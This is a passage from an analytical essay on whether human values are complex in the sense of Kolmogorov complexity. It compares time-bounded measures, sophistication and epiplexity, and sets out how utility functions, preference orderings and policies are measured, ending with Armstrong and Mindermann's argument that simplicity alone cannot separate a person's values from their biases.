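Kt(x) = min{|p| + log t : p outputs x within t steps}.

In Kt, doubling a program's running time counts the same as adding one bit to its length. This rule comes from a search procedure that *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) describes. In phase i, the search runs each program p of at most i bits for 2^(i−|p|) steps, so a program one bit longer gets half as much time. The search therefore reaches x in the first phase whose number is at least Kt(x). Both K^t and Kt are still in use. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) defines them together, along with versions for programs that can use random bits.

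Kt adds only a small penalty for the time needed to simulate the universe. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd used the universe's energy and age to calculate that it can have performed at most about 10^120 elementary operations. On a machine that could perform the simulation in 10^120 steps, Kt would add the base-2 logarithm of that number, about 399 bits, to the length of the program.

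Lloyd also estimated, erring on the high side, that all the world's computers had performed at most 10^31 operations in the two years to about 2001. Running for 10^31 steps adds 103 bits to a program's Kt, only 296 fewer than running for 10^120. Kt therefore hardly distinguishes a computation that people could manage from one that would take the computing capacity of the whole universe. This makes sense for a measure based on search, because finding a program of 110,000 bits by trial takes around 2^110,000 steps, and even 10^120 is negligible compared with that.

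However, Lloyd's figures are the minimum for a quantum computer, and the usual reference machines are classical. The straightforward way to simulate n quantum bits on a classical machine is to track 2^n numbers, which takes at least 2^n steps and so adds at least n bits to Kt. Simulating 10^90 quantum bits would add at least 10^90 bits. Simulating more than about 10 million quantum bits this way would give a higher Kt than a program that simply quotes a 10-million-bit specification. Nobody has proved that classical machines have no faster method, and a program might be able to re-run evolution with simplified physics. But as far as we know, Kt(V) could depend on whether the reference machine is quantum or classical, and the invariance theorem doesn't cover differences in speed.

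Schmidhuber's speed prior, from 2002, applies a similar charge to probabilities. In the variant that Filan and colleagues propose, the probability of a string is the sum of

2^(−|p|) / t

over all programs p that output it, where t is the running time of p. The strings that take more than t steps to compute have a total probability of at most 1/t. In Schmidhuber's original version, the top of the fraction is in effect 2^(−2|p|), so length counts double relative to time. Neither version does much against a short program that takes 10^120 steps. Such programs lose a factor of 2^399 for slowness, but a fast program that is 10,000 bits longer loses at least 2^10,000.

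Penalizing slow programs does little harm to prediction. Filan and colleagues prove that if a fast program generates a sequence of bits, a predictor based on their prior makes errors whose number grows only logarithmically with the sequence's length. However, computing the prior exactly would take far too long.

In the 1970s, Charles Bennett instead measured running time separately. The logical depth of an object is roughly the time its shortest program takes to produce it. This simple version is unstable because a program one bit longer might be vastly faster, so one improved version uses the running time of the fastest program within s bits of the shortest. *Occam's Razor, Boltzmann's Brain and Wigner's Friend* (Bennett 2018) describes a row of ones as shallow because a short program prints it quickly, and a random string as shallow because its shortest program just contains a copy of it.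 A deep object takes a long computation to produce from any concise description. Bennett's early example was the sequence of bases in DNA, which he thought most likely came from a very long evolutionary process.

Human values may well be deep in this sense, with a short description that takes an immense amount of computation to expand. That would explain why nobody has found the description, and it would be nearly as much of a problem for programmers as high complexity.

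To compare these measures, suppose that V has only two programs worth considering. The first simulates the universe. It is 110,000 bits long and takes 10^120 steps on a machine that can handle quantum physics efficiently. The second is 10 million bits long and takes a billion steps.

| Measure | Result for V | What someone has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| K | 110,000 bits | The machine |
| K^t with a limit of 10^20 steps | 10,000,000 bits | The machine and the time limit |
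| Kt | About 110,400 bits | The machine and the price of time |
| Depth, with s = 1,000 | 10^120 steps | The machine and s |

Every repair adds a choice to the definition. Levin's measure adds one bit each time the running time doubles, which is natural for searching through programs, but excluding useless computations would take a far larger penalty. Only the time limit gives the result the thesis needs here, and it does so because we chose a limit that excludes the simulation.

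Computer scientists have started to apply time and memory limits to description lengths for neural networks. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, study transformers, the type of network behind most large language models. They prove that some ways of scoring a transformer's description length approach the best possible compression of any dataset, up to an additive constant, as the limits on time and memory increase. Because of that constant, the same difficulty arises again for single objects like V.

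An experiment by Shaw and colleagues shows how far a measured description length can be from the shortest one. The task was to say whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. They built a solution by hand that took about 870 bits to describe and was right every time, even on inputs longer than those used in training. A network they trained from random starting weights to minimise the same score took about 2.8 million bits, over 3,000 times as many. It fitted its training data perfectly but got only 60 per cent of the longer inputs right. If a network trained to reproduce human verdicts took 10 million bits to describe, that figure would be an upper limit on the complexity of those verdicts, and perhaps a very loose one.

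### Structure and noise

Suppose that the judge from the toy model, who rules on 1,048,576 situations, follows a principle that takes 500 bits to write but departs from it at random in 1 per cent of cases, perhaps because of tiredness. Recording which cases are the exceptions takes about 85,000 bits. The judge's full table of verdicts therefore has a complexity of about 85,500 bits, more than 99 per cent of which describes the exceptions. The coin-tossing judge's table has an even higher complexity, about a million bits. Vitányi's *Meaningful Information* classes nearly all the bits of a typical random string as meaningless information.

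A two-part code separates the principle from the exceptions. The first part describes a set S that contains the object x, and the second part says which member of S it is. The total length is

K(S) + log|S|,

where |S| is the number of members. For the tired judge, S could be the set of all tables that differ from the principle in exactly 10,486 places. Describing S takes little more than 500 bits, and picking out the right table takes about 85,000. Semenov and colleagues quote an older survey's example, in which the first part would describe the *Mona Lisa* "up to brush strokes".

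The same object can have many two-part codes of nearly the same total length. At one extreme, S can contain only x, and then every accidental detail is in the first part. *Algorithmic Statistics* recommends the simplest set for which the total is as short as the shortest ordinary program. The complexity of that set is close to what Moshe Koppel called sophistication in 1988. With an allowance of c bits, it is

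soph_c(x) = min{K(S) : x is in S and K(S) + log|S| ≤ K(x) + c}.

A string of ones has low sophistication because it is simple. A string of coin flips also has low sophistication, because S can be the set of all strings of that length. The tired judge's verdicts have a sophistication of a little over 500 bits.

Sophistication suits the thesis better in that it excludes people's inconsistency, which nobody means when they say that values are complex, but it also excludes too much else. The 1,000 yes-or-no features that history settled at random might include whether people enjoy sweetness or music. Given definitions of the features, the set of all possible combinations has a very short description, so the 1,000 answers go into the second part along with the effects of tiredness. An AI builder would still need those answers, because people care about them. Arbital describes values as a large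 number of independent facts, and the more independent the facts are, the more of them count as noise under sophistication.

The thesis therefore has to use K, applied to a version of V from which someone has already removed the mistakes. A two-part code can't remove them, because it separates regular from irregular detail, while the thesis depends on which details matter to people. Arbital's truth condition is safer here too, because a goal that achieves enough of the possible value can leave out any detail that makes little difference.

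Slow programs cause a worse problem for sophistication. Suppose again that the shortest program for V simulates the universe, is 110,000 bits long and runs for 10^120 steps. Let S be the set of all outputs that programs of at most 110,000 bits print within 10^120 steps. Describing S takes only those two numbers and some code for running programs, perhaps 1,000 bits in all. S has fewer than 2^110,001 members, so picking out V takes at most 110,001 more bits. The total is within about 1,000 bits of the shortest program's length. If c allows that difference, the sophistication of V is at most about 1,000 bits, and the laws of physics count as part of the noise.

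The same argument works for anything whose shortest program finishes in a time we can describe briefly. A string can have high sophistication only if all its near-shortest programs run for an extremely long time. *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (2013) makes this exact by proving that, for strings of n bits, sophistication and a version of logical depth differ by at most a term of order log n. This version measures time using B(k), the fast-growing function of maximum running times that Bédard defines. B(k) is far larger than 10^120 even for fairly small k, so the whole history of the universe counts as a short computation by this measure.

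Some strings have high sophistication. Grünwald and Vitányi report a proof that for some strings the simplest adequate set contains essentially nothing but the string itself, so they can't be divided into structure and noise. But nobody can point to a clear example, because proving that a particular string is highly sophisticated would also prove that its K is high, which is impossible beyond a few thousand bits by Chaitin's theorem.

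A more practical method is to blur the object, then measure what remains. *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (2014) does this for a simulation of cream mixing into coffee, because it found no efficient way to approximate sophistication or depth, even with limits on computing resources. It blurs the picture over squares of neighbouring cells, which is reasonable because neighbouring cells affect each other. Doing the same for values would mean treating some moral differences as too small to matter, and there is nothing like physical distance to guide the choice of which differences to ignore.

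### What an observer with limited time has to learn

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, deal with slow programs and noise together. They consider only models that run within a time limit T. A model here is a program P that assigns probabilities to possible data, and X is the data, treated as random. Let P* be the model that minimises

|P| + the average of log 1/P(X).

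This is a two-part code in which the first part has to run fast. The length of P* is the epiplexity of the data, the amount of structure that an observer with limited time can extract. The second term, calculated for P*, is the time-bounded entropy, the amount of information that looks random to such an observer.

Encryption shows how this differs from K^t. A good pseudorandom generator stretches a short secret key into a long string that no fast program without the key can tell from coin flips. If the key has 256 bits and the string has a million, K^t is only 256 bits plus the length of the generator, because a fast program that contains the key can print the string. But Finzi and colleagues prove that if the generator is secure, its output has almost the maximum time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity.

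They also trained language models to predict simple cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. The rules are equally short, but the results differed. The models soon predicted the data from rule 15 perfectly. They couldn't learn to predict the data from rule 30 at all, so its entropy was high and its epiplexity low. On rule 54, the models kept improving as training went on, and the epiplexity was high.

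An observer with limited time may have to learn more than is contained in the process that produced the data. In Conway's Game of Life, a few lines of code determine everything that happens on a grid of cells. Someone with unlimited time could run the code, but someone with little time would do better to learn the recurring shapes, how fast they move and what happens when they collide. Describing all this takes a longer program than the rules do.

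Human values could be similar. Even if the laws of physics imply them, an AI that can't simulate the universe would need concepts such as a person, a promise or a friendship, and these may not have short definitions that run quickly. Of the measures here, epiplexity comes closest to expressing this version of the thesis, that values are complex for any agent that has to use them in a reasonable time.

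Epiplexity is still far from establishing the claim. It depends on the time limit and on the machine. It also describes a source of data and typically grows with the size of the dataset, so someone would have to decide which human verdicts to collect and how many. Finzi and colleagues have estimated it for chess games, text, images and other data using trained neural networks, which may miss shorter models, as the network in the odd-or-even task did. Their theorem that high epiplexity exists relies on a standard cryptographic assumption, and it guarantees only growth in proportion to log n for n bits of data, which would be about 20 bits for a million bits of data.

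Epiplexity also leaves out some of what an AI builder would have to supply. The definition of sweetness would count as structure, but if chance events in history determined whether people enjoy it, the answer would count as entropy. A full specification needs both the structure and the entropy, except for any entropy that records mistakes, and none of these measures distinguishes mistakes from merely arbitrary preferences.

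## Is the thing measured a utility function, a preference ordering or a policy?

Suppose Ana is choosing among eight holiday destinations. We could describe what she wants in at least three ways, and each takes a different number of bits.

Her preference ordering ranks the destinations from best to worst. If there are no ties, 8! = 40,320 rankings are possible, so picking out hers takes log 40,320, or about 15 bits. Her utility function gives each destination a number, which takes 64 bits at 8 bits per number. Her policy says which destination she would choose from every menu a travel agent might offer. There are 28 menus of two destinations, 56 of three, and so on, and a menu of k destinations allows k different choices. An arbitrary policy therefore takes

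28 log 2 + 56 log 3 + 70 log 4 + 56 log 5 + 28 log 6 + 8 log 7 + log 8 ≈ 485 bits.

So the same person gets 15, 64 or 485 bits, depending on whether we measure a ranking, a utility function or a policy. These figures are for typical cases and assume the program already has the list of destinations. Some rankings, such as alphabetical order, are much simpler.

If Ana is consistent, meaning she always takes the highest-ranked destination on the menu, most of the 485 bits are unnecessary. A program for her policy needs only her ranking and a short instruction. We can also recover the ranking from her choices on the 28 menus of two, so her ordering and her policy have nearly the same complexity. But only 40,320 of the roughly 2^485 possible policies come from a ranking. Someone who picks Rome when offered Rome and Oslo, but Oslo when Cairo is also on the menu, has a policy that no ranking could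 produce.

The 64 bits of utility include how much better Ana thinks one destination is than another, which no choice between guaranteed outcomes can reveal. Whether that information is part of her values depends on whether we care what she would do when the outcome is uncertain.

### What a utility function takes as its input

Before anyone can measure a utility function, they have to say what it assigns numbers to. The usual candidates are the agent's experiences, states of the world, and whole histories of what happened and what the agent did.

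*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023), which sets out a research programme for a mathematical theory of agents, notes that AIXI's utility depends only on what it directly observes. Kosoy points out that an agent might instead care about something it never observes, such as the number of people who have malaria, and that humans are arguably agents of this kind.

The choice of input changes how much the program has to compute, as the choice of encoding does. If the input is what the agent sees and hears, for example, the program has to estimate the number of malaria cases from that. Let U(w) be the utility of world w, and let P be a set of probabilities that connects worlds with observations. The utility of an observation o is then

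U′(o) = the average of U(w) over all worlds w, weighted by their probability given o.

If a program can calculate this average, K(U′) is at most K(U) + K(P) plus a constant. K(P) is the complexity of a model of the world and could easily be much larger than K(U). Kosoy also objects that different agents have different observations and no natural set of probabilities covers them all, so we couldn't say that two agents want the same thing. This is a serious problem for the complexity thesis, which is about giving an AI the same goals as people.

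Utility functions over histories have the opposite problem, because they can describe any behaviour. In the discussion under *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin*, a forum post on when behaviour is best described by a goal, one commenter imagines an agent that always moves from state A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A. If each move shows a preference, the agent prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, and no assignment of numbers to the three states can represent that. But a utility function over histories can assign 1 to every history in which the agent kept to the cycle and 0 to the rest.

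Xu and Rivera (2024) note in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* that expected utility maximisation can trivially describe any behaviour if the utility function is defined over histories of actions. Such a utility function contains a copy of the policy, so its complexity is about K(policy). It also represents every reflex and habit as something the agent wants.

We can't exclude histories, though, because some human values seem to be about them. Two worlds could be identical today even if somebody broke a promise in one and kept it in the other, and many people think that difference matters. So the domain has to include histories, and the measure has to somehow discount utility functions that merely record what the agent does.

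### Precision, rescaling and shaping

Almost every real number has infinite Kolmogorov complexity. Programs are finite strings, so we can number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, but Georg Cantor proved that nobody can number all the real numbers this way. Most real numbers therefore have digits that no program generates. Suzuki and Wang make the same point about functions in general when they restrict their theory to computable ones.

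If the strength of Ana's liking for Rome were such a number, her utility function would have infinite complexity, even with only eight outcomes. The complexity thesis would then be true of her, but equally true of a snail that preferred one leaf to another. To avoid this, we have to fix a precision. Specifying a typical number between 0 and 1 to within a thousandth takes about 10 bits, and each further decimal digit adds about 3.3. If Ana can't distinguish a 70 per cent chance of something from a 71 per cent chance, there is little reason to record her utilities to more than about 7 bits.

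Utilities also have no natural zero or unit. The commuter from the start of this report gave 10 to arriving dry and on time, 6 to wet and on time, and 1 to dry and late. If we subtract 1 from each number and divide by 9, we get 1, 5/9 and 0, and the commuter makes the same choices, including choices between gambles. In general, aU + b describes the same preferences as U for any positive number a and any number b. But K(aU + b) can be far larger than K(U). Adding the same number with a million random digits to all three utilities would lengthen the shortest program by about 3.3 million bits without changing the commuter's choices.

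The complexity of the preferences therefore has to be a minimum over all the equivalent functions:

K([U]) = min{K(aU + b) : a > 0}.

The precision has to be a fraction of the gap between the best and worst outcomes. Otherwise we could shrink all the utilities towards zero until a program that always prints 0 was accurate enough. For Ana, we can set the utility of the worst destination to 0 and that of the best to 255. Her utility function then takes about 54 bits instead of 64, because we only have to say which destination is worst and which is best, and give numbers to the other six.

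A measure of goal-directedness can give silly results if it depends on the scale of the utility function. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) consider a mouse that always runs towards a piece of cheese. If getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1, a standard model of approximately rational behaviour predicts that the mouse will run towards it about 88 per cent of the time. Doubling both numbers raises the prediction to 98 per cent, so the mouse looks more goal-directed although nothing about it has changed. MacDermott and colleagues design their measure so that rescaling makes no difference.

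Reward functions can vary in another way, known as potential shaping. Suppose that an agent adds up its rewards over time and multiplies the reward at each step by a further factor γ, between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. Choose any bounded function Φ that gives a number to each state. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to its reward. Over a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the additions come to

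γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

Everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. All policies gain or lose the same amount, so the best policy does not change.

For example, let γ be 1/2, and suppose that a traveller goes from home to a station and then to an office, with a reward of 0 for the first leg and 8 for the second. The total is 0 + 1/2 × 8 = 4. Now let Φ be 4 at the station and 0 elsewhere. The reward becomes 2 for the first leg and 8 − 4 = 4 for the second, so the total is still 2 + 1/2 × 4 = 4. Under the new reward function the traveller seems to like stations, but the resulting behaviour is the same.

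Φ could be a table of a billion random numbers, so the K of a reward function can also be arbitrarily large for a given set of aims, and we have to minimise over Φ as well. This affects the evidence from psychology, because a creature with many small rewards for intermediate steps might have a simple aim and a complicated Φ. I doubt that this explains much of human motivation, because the extra rewards would have to cancel exactly, and people go on eating sugar long after it stops serving any further purpose.

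### From utilities to orderings and back

A program for a utility function can easily be turned into one for a preference ordering. Given two outcomes, the new program runs the old one on both and compares the results. If the utilities are fractions, this always works, and the comparison adds a fixed number of bits:

K(ordering) ≤ K(utility function) + a constant.

Going the other way is less obvious, because an ordering contains no numbers. Suppose that a program can list the outcomes as x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, and that for any two of them it can say which is better or that they are equally good. Define

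u(xₙ) = the sum of 2^(−k) over all k for which x_k ranks below xₙ.

If x_m ranks below xₙ, then everything below x_m is also below xₙ, and x_m itself adds a further 2^(−m) to the sum for xₙ. So u(xₙ) is larger than u(x_m) by at least 2^(−m). If two outcomes are equally good, exactly the same outcomes rank below both, and they get the same number. To calculate u(xₙ) to within 2^(−N), a program only has to compare xₙ with the first N outcomes, since all the later terms together add at most 2^(−N). The code for this is the same for every ordering, so

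K(u) ≤ K(ordering) + a constant.

When the outcomes of choices are certain, a preference ordering and the simplest utility function that agrees with it have almost the same complexity. This helps the complexity thesis, because people who disagree about whether values are "really" numbers can still agree on how complex values are.

The construction needs a list of outcomes and a reliable test for ties. Richter and Wong (1996), in *Computability of Preference, Utility, and Demand*, proved a similar result where neither is available. They consider bundles of goods whose quantities can be any computable real numbers, which are numbers whose digits a Turing machine can generate. No program can list all these bundles. Nor can a program generally detect that two bundles are equally good, because two numbers that agree for a million digits may differ at the next one. Richter and Wong therefore use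 only strict preference. They match a sequence of simple bundles to the fractions between 0 and 1 in order of preference, then place every other bundle according to which simple bundles are better than it. They prove that a preference is computable if and only if some program computes a utility function for it, but they give no figure for the program's length.

### Gambles and gaps

The utilities this construction produces depend on the order of the list. If the commuter's list is "dry and on time, wet and on time, dry and late", the utilities are 3/8, 1/8 and 0, so the middle outcome, wet and on time, is a third of the way up from the worst to the best. If we reverse the list, the same three outcomes get 3/4, 1/2 and 0, and the middle outcome is two thirds of the way up. The commuter's own figure was 5/9.

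This matters when a choice involves a gamble. The commuter would rather be wet and on time for certain than take an even chance of the best or worst outcome, since 5/9 is more than 1/2. With the utilities from the unreversed list, the middle outcome is worth only 1/3, so the program would choose the gamble. An ordering of outcomes doesn't contain this information, which accounts for nearly 40 of the 54 bits in Ana's case.

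We could instead begin with an ordering of gambles. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s when such an ordering comes from a utility function. Lopez-Wild (2024), in *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*, gives their three conditions:

- The agent can compare any two gambles, and its preferences don't go round in circles.
- If the agent likes gamble Q at least as much as P, it also likes a coin toss between Q and a third gamble R at least as much as the same toss between P and R.
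- No gamble is infinitely better or worse than another.

If all three hold, there is a utility function u such that the agent prefers whichever gamble has the higher average u. A program can find u from the ordering by comparing outcomes with gambles. It first checks whether the commuter prefers being wet and on time for certain to an even chance of the best and worst outcomes. If so, it raises the chance of the best outcome to 75 per cent; if not, it lowers it to 25 per cent. Each comparison halves the range, so seven comparisons fix the utility to within one part in 128. The program is the same for every agent, so the ordering of gambles and the rescaled utility function again have the same complexity, up to a constant.

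The sum of powers of 2 can't replace this procedure. If we listed all the gambles with rational probabilities and applied the sum to them, the resulting numbers would be in the right order. But the number for an even gamble would generally not be the average of the numbers for its two outcomes, so the numbers wouldn't be utilities in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense.

Real people may break the conditions. Some give extra weight to unlikely disasters, and Lopez-Wild mentions a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak that allows for this. A program can still describe their preferences over gambles, but it has to include their attitude to risk as well as their utilities. The ordering of gambles is therefore more general than a utility function, and its complexity is well defined even when no utility function fits it.

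A more serious difficulty is that people can't always compare two options. Lopez-Wild reports two reasons to doubt that they can: having preferences over every possible gamble is too demanding, and some alternatives may be incommensurable. For example, a student may be unable to choose between a career in music and one in medicine. If someone offers her £100 to choose music, she may still be unable to choose, even though she prefers music with the £100 to music without it. If she were indifferent between the two careers, she would choose music with the £100.

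No single utility function describes the student's preferences. If we list the options as music, music with £100, and medicine, the sum of powers of 2 gives them utilities of 0, 1/2 and 0. That makes music with £100 better than medicine, a preference she doesn't have. A common repair is to use several utility functions and count one option as better than another only if every function ranks it higher. One function could rank medicine first, another could rank it last, and both would rank music with £100 above music alone.

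Gaps in someone's preferences don't make the preferences simpler to describe. Eight outcomes have 431,723,379 possible orderings if we allow some pairs to be incomparable, so a typical one takes about 29 bits to describe, nearly twice as many as a complete ranking. Filling the gaps by assumption could therefore lower or raise the complexity, depending on how arbitrary the assumptions are.

Kosoy is not persuaded by the objection that humans have no utility function. She compares human values to the sun's centre of mass. It isn't perfectly well defined either, because it is unclear which particles belong to the sun, but astronomers still use it. This seems a fair defence of utility functions as a model, but it limits what we can learn from K. The hundredth decimal place of the sun's centre of mass would depend on which particles we chose to count, and if a utility function only approximates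 human values, some of its bits likewise describe the model and not the people.

### What the complexity of a policy shows

A policy is the only one of these objects that other people can observe directly, at least in part, so it is tempting to measure that. For an ideal agent, the result would be informative. Suppose that the agent has utility function U, knows how its environment E works, and follows a planning rule that tries every course of action and takes the best. A program for its policy can contain those three parts and nothing else:

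K(policy) ≤ K(U) + K(E) + K(planning rule) + a constant.

For example, a table of perfect chess play would list a move for every position. But a short program can play perfectly by encoding the rules, counting a win as 1, a draw as 1/2 and a loss as 0, and searching every line of play to the end. The program would be hopelessly slow, but K doesn't depend on speed.

A random policy, by contrast, is almost certain to be complex, like the table of the judge who tosses a coin in every case. *Goals and short descriptions* makes this point about lookup tables in general. An agent with this policy wants nothing in particular, yet its policy could easily be more complex than an ideal chess player's. High K(policy) is therefore evidence of complex values only if we already know the agent is close to ideal. People aren't close to ideal, and distinguishing their values from their mistakes is a separate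 problem.

A policy can also be much simpler than the values behind it. *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026) studies policies that divide the possible situations into a few regions and take one action in each. Under its assumptions, describing the best policy for a large problem takes about as many bits as describing the boundaries between the regions. If there are 1,000 levels of rain, and the commuter cycles below a certain level and takes the bus above it, a table of actions takes 1,000 bits but the boundary takes only about 10. Many different utility functions would put the boundary in the same place. The commuter may also have elaborate views about friendship and music that never affect the journey to work, and we can learn little about them from a short policy in that one setting.

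### Subtracting one complexity from another

Kosoy's proposal is to compare the complexity of a policy with that of the goal that explains it. It gives each policy π a score for how goal-directed it is:

g(π) = the largest value, over all U and M, of [min{K(π′) : π′ does at least as well as π} − K(U, M)].

U is a utility function that the agent might be pursuing. M is a universal machine that stands for its beliefs, because Solomonoff's method gives more probability to environments with short programs on M. "At least as well" means that π′ has at least as much expected utility as π, judged by U and M. (Strictly, the largest value is a limit that no single pair need reach.)

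K(π′) is the length of the shortest program for a policy that does as well as π. Kosoy uses this instead of K(π) so that pointless detail doesn't count. If an agent makes paperclips while tapping its feet in a random rhythm, a simpler policy without the tapping does just as well, so the rhythm adds nothing to the score.

The term K(U, M) penalizes complex explanations. A utility function that rewards doing exactly what π does has to contain π, so K(U, M) is at least about K(π). The other term is at most K(π), so the difference is roughly zero or less. Hiding the policy in the agent's beliefs fails for the same reason. Leike and Hutter's machine, which makes AIXI expect zero reward forever if it departs from a policy, has to contain that policy, so the policy's complexity counts toward K(U, M).

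Suppose instead that a goal and a set of beliefs together take 1,000 bits, and that no program shorter than 50,000 bits makes as many paperclips as π. Then g(π) is at least 49,000. Kosoy describes the score informally as the number of bits of the policy that contribute to its agency. The score can't exceed K(π) by more than a constant, and changing the reference machine shifts it by at most a constant.

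The formula allows high scores despite the inequality for ideal agents because the inequality assumes that a program can carry out the planning. Under that assumption, a policy is little more complex than its goal, environment and planning rule combined, so no policy could score highly. But no program can plan perfectly with Solomonoff's beliefs. AIXI scores infinity because no computable policy matches it, and computable policies can score arbitrarily high by approximating it ever more closely.

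This makes the score less useful for creatures like us. A short planner that searched by brute force for 10^120 steps could probably do as well as a clever animal by the animal's own standards, so the animal would get a low score even though it plainly pursues goals. Kosoy acknowledges that the formula shares AIXI's problems and expects to replace K and Solomonoff's method with versions that limit computing resources.

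*Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* proposes a similar subtraction, which it calls telos. Telos is the complexity of an agent's behaviour minus the complexity of the simplest utility function that the behaviour maximises. Every behaviour maximises a function that always returns 0, so the post adds to the utility function's complexity the bits needed to pick out the actual behaviour from all the others that would do equally well. A paperclip maximiser has a lot of telos, while a pocket calculator has almost none, because the simplest statement of the calculator's goal is to output the right answer, which is as long as a description of what it does.

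The post places humans in between, on the suspicion that even the simplest utility function for a human is not much shorter than a list of the adaptations that evolution produced. This restates the complexity thesis as a comparison between values and behaviour, so it needs no absolute threshold for "complex". Nobody has measured either length for a person, and the post gives no estimate.

Xu and Rivera needed a measure they could compute, since Kosoy's formula requires a search through all utility functions and machines. They replaced the complexity of a reward function with its sparsity, the share of transitions between states that earn no reward. One of their experiments used artificial worlds with 10 states and four actions in each. There are 4^10 possible policy tables in such a world, so specifying one takes 20 bits. If only one of the 40 transitions earns a reward, specifying which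 one takes about 5 bits, so explaining a policy by such a goal can save about 15 bits.

They trained classifiers to distinguish policies chosen at random from policies that were optimal for randomly placed rewards. The best clue was whether the policy stayed put in some state, which optimal policies did less often. This suggests that goal-directed policies have recognisable features, at least in tiny worlds. But the sparsity of a reward function is a crude substitute for K, because rewards on every transition can follow a one-line rule, while rewards on only a few can depend on a long list of arbitrary numbers.

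### Does a vast number of situations need a vast description?

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that specifying a complete utility function is "fundamentally impossible". Variables in the real world interact, which creates too many possible outcomes for any physical computer to map and evaluate. In chess, with about 30 moves available at each of 60 turns, there are 30^60, or about 4 × 10^88, sequences of play. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a chatbot could give 10^2000 different 500-word answers.

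These numbers correctly measure the size of a table, but a utility function doesn't have to be a table. A program that scores a finished game of chess needs only the rules to give the right score for any of the 4 × 10^88 sequences. A one-line program that counts the letter e assigns a number to each of the 10^2000 answers, though that number would be a poor guide to quality.

Heylighen's argument conflates three tasks. Specifying a utility function means writing a program for it, and K measures the length of that program. Evaluating one outcome means running the program once, which may be quick. Finding the best outcome may require running it on very many candidates. The explosion matters for this third task, because nobody can search 10^2000 answers one by one. That is a good reason to think that no agent maximises a utility function perfectly. Heylighen uses it to argue against the idea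 of a superintelligence that plans for every obstacle, but it is no reason to think that the function itself is long.

His own account of language models contains a counterexample. He says that they choose each word by estimating how probable it is, given the text so far. By multiplying those probabilities, a model can assign a number to any of the 10^2000 answers, although its parameters fit on ordinary disks. Probabilities aren't utilities, but this shows that a finite program can score every answer in a domain this large with a rule much more subtle than counting letters. A person, whose brain is also finite, can read any one of those answers and judge whether it is good.

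The number of situations would matter if the verdicts were close to patternless, like the coin-tossing judge's. Heylighen needs the further premise that they are, because it doesn't follow from the size of the domain.

Measuring the verdicts one at a time doesn't help, because every system of yes-or-no values would then count as simple, including the coin-tosser's. Suzuki and Wang studied what limits how short a faithful explanation of a capable AI can be. They found that the complexity of the whole rule linking questions to answers doesn't set this limit, and instead used the average complexity of an answer given its question. That average can be large for essays or images, but for yes-or-no verdicts it is never more than a few bits, because one short program prints "yes" and another prints "no".

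Heylighen has a better argument elsewhere in the paper. Someone who buys a product may care about its price, safety, beauty, reliability, sustainability and much else. Even with a list of 24 criteria, he says, we wouldn't know how to weigh them, and they may not simply add up. By our rough estimate, 24 weights at 8 bits each take 192 bits. If every pair of criteria also interacts, the weights for the 276 pairs take another 2,208 bits. If each criterion is either met or not, there are 2^24 combinations, and giving each one its own arbitrary 8-bit value takes about 134 million bits.

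The list of criteria is the same in all three cases, so the complexity comes almost entirely from how they combine. Psychologists could study this by asking people to judge many combinations and checking how well a rule with few interactions predicts the remaining judgments. They would still have to add the bits needed to define the criteria, and defining "beauty" alone might take more bits than all the weights.

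## Can values be separated from behaviour by choosing the simplest explanation?

Ben resolves every morning to have salad for lunch, and at lunch he eats cake. Perhaps he values his health but has a weak will. Or perhaps he values cake, and makes the resolution because it lets him feel virtuous for a few hours. Both explanations fit everything he does. When explanations fit the evidence equally well, people usually apply Occam's razor and prefer the simplest. Kolmogorov complexity makes that rule exact by defining the simplest explanation as the one with the shortest program.

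Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that choosing the simplest explanation of people's behaviour doesn't recover their values. If they are right, a person's behaviour doesn't determine how complex that person's values are either.

### Planners and rewards

Their model splits a person into a reward function R, with values between −1 and 1, and a planner p. The planner takes any reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all of the person's rationality, biases, forgetfulness and weakness of will. A pair (p, R) is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π.

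Ben has two states, morning and lunch, and in each he chooses salad or cake. In the morning, the choice is a resolution. His policy π is to choose salad in the morning and cake at lunch. According to the weak-will explanation, his reward is 1 for salad and 0 for cake in both states. In the morning, his planner picks the action with the higher reward. At lunch, when he can see the cake, the planner first adds 1.5 to the cake's reward, and since 1.5 is more than 1, he eats the cake. The planner also determines what Ben would do if he had other values. If his reward for cake were −1, the added 1.5 would raise it only to 0.5, and he would eat the salad.

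Armstrong and Mindermann assume that we know π perfectly, so the great deal of doubt that remains doesn't come from a shortage of data. For every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. The proof takes p to be the planner that returns π whatever reward it receives. In another version of the paper, *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann call this proof trivial. They compare the result to David Hume's argument that we can't deduce what ought to be from what is.

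They also calculate how much an AI could lose by guessing wrong. The regret of a policy is the reward it misses compared with the best policy available. Take the reward function R for which the gap between the best and worst policies is largest, and call that gap G. No policy can have a regret above G. Now take any policy the AI might choose, and let v be its value under R. Its regret is then

best − v if R is correct, and v − worst if −R is correct,

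because reversing the sign of every reward turns the worst policy into the best. The two regrets add up to G, so at least one of them is G/2 or more. Since R and −R are both compatible with everything Ben does, watching him can't rule out either. Every policy therefore has a worst-case regret of at least half the maximum.

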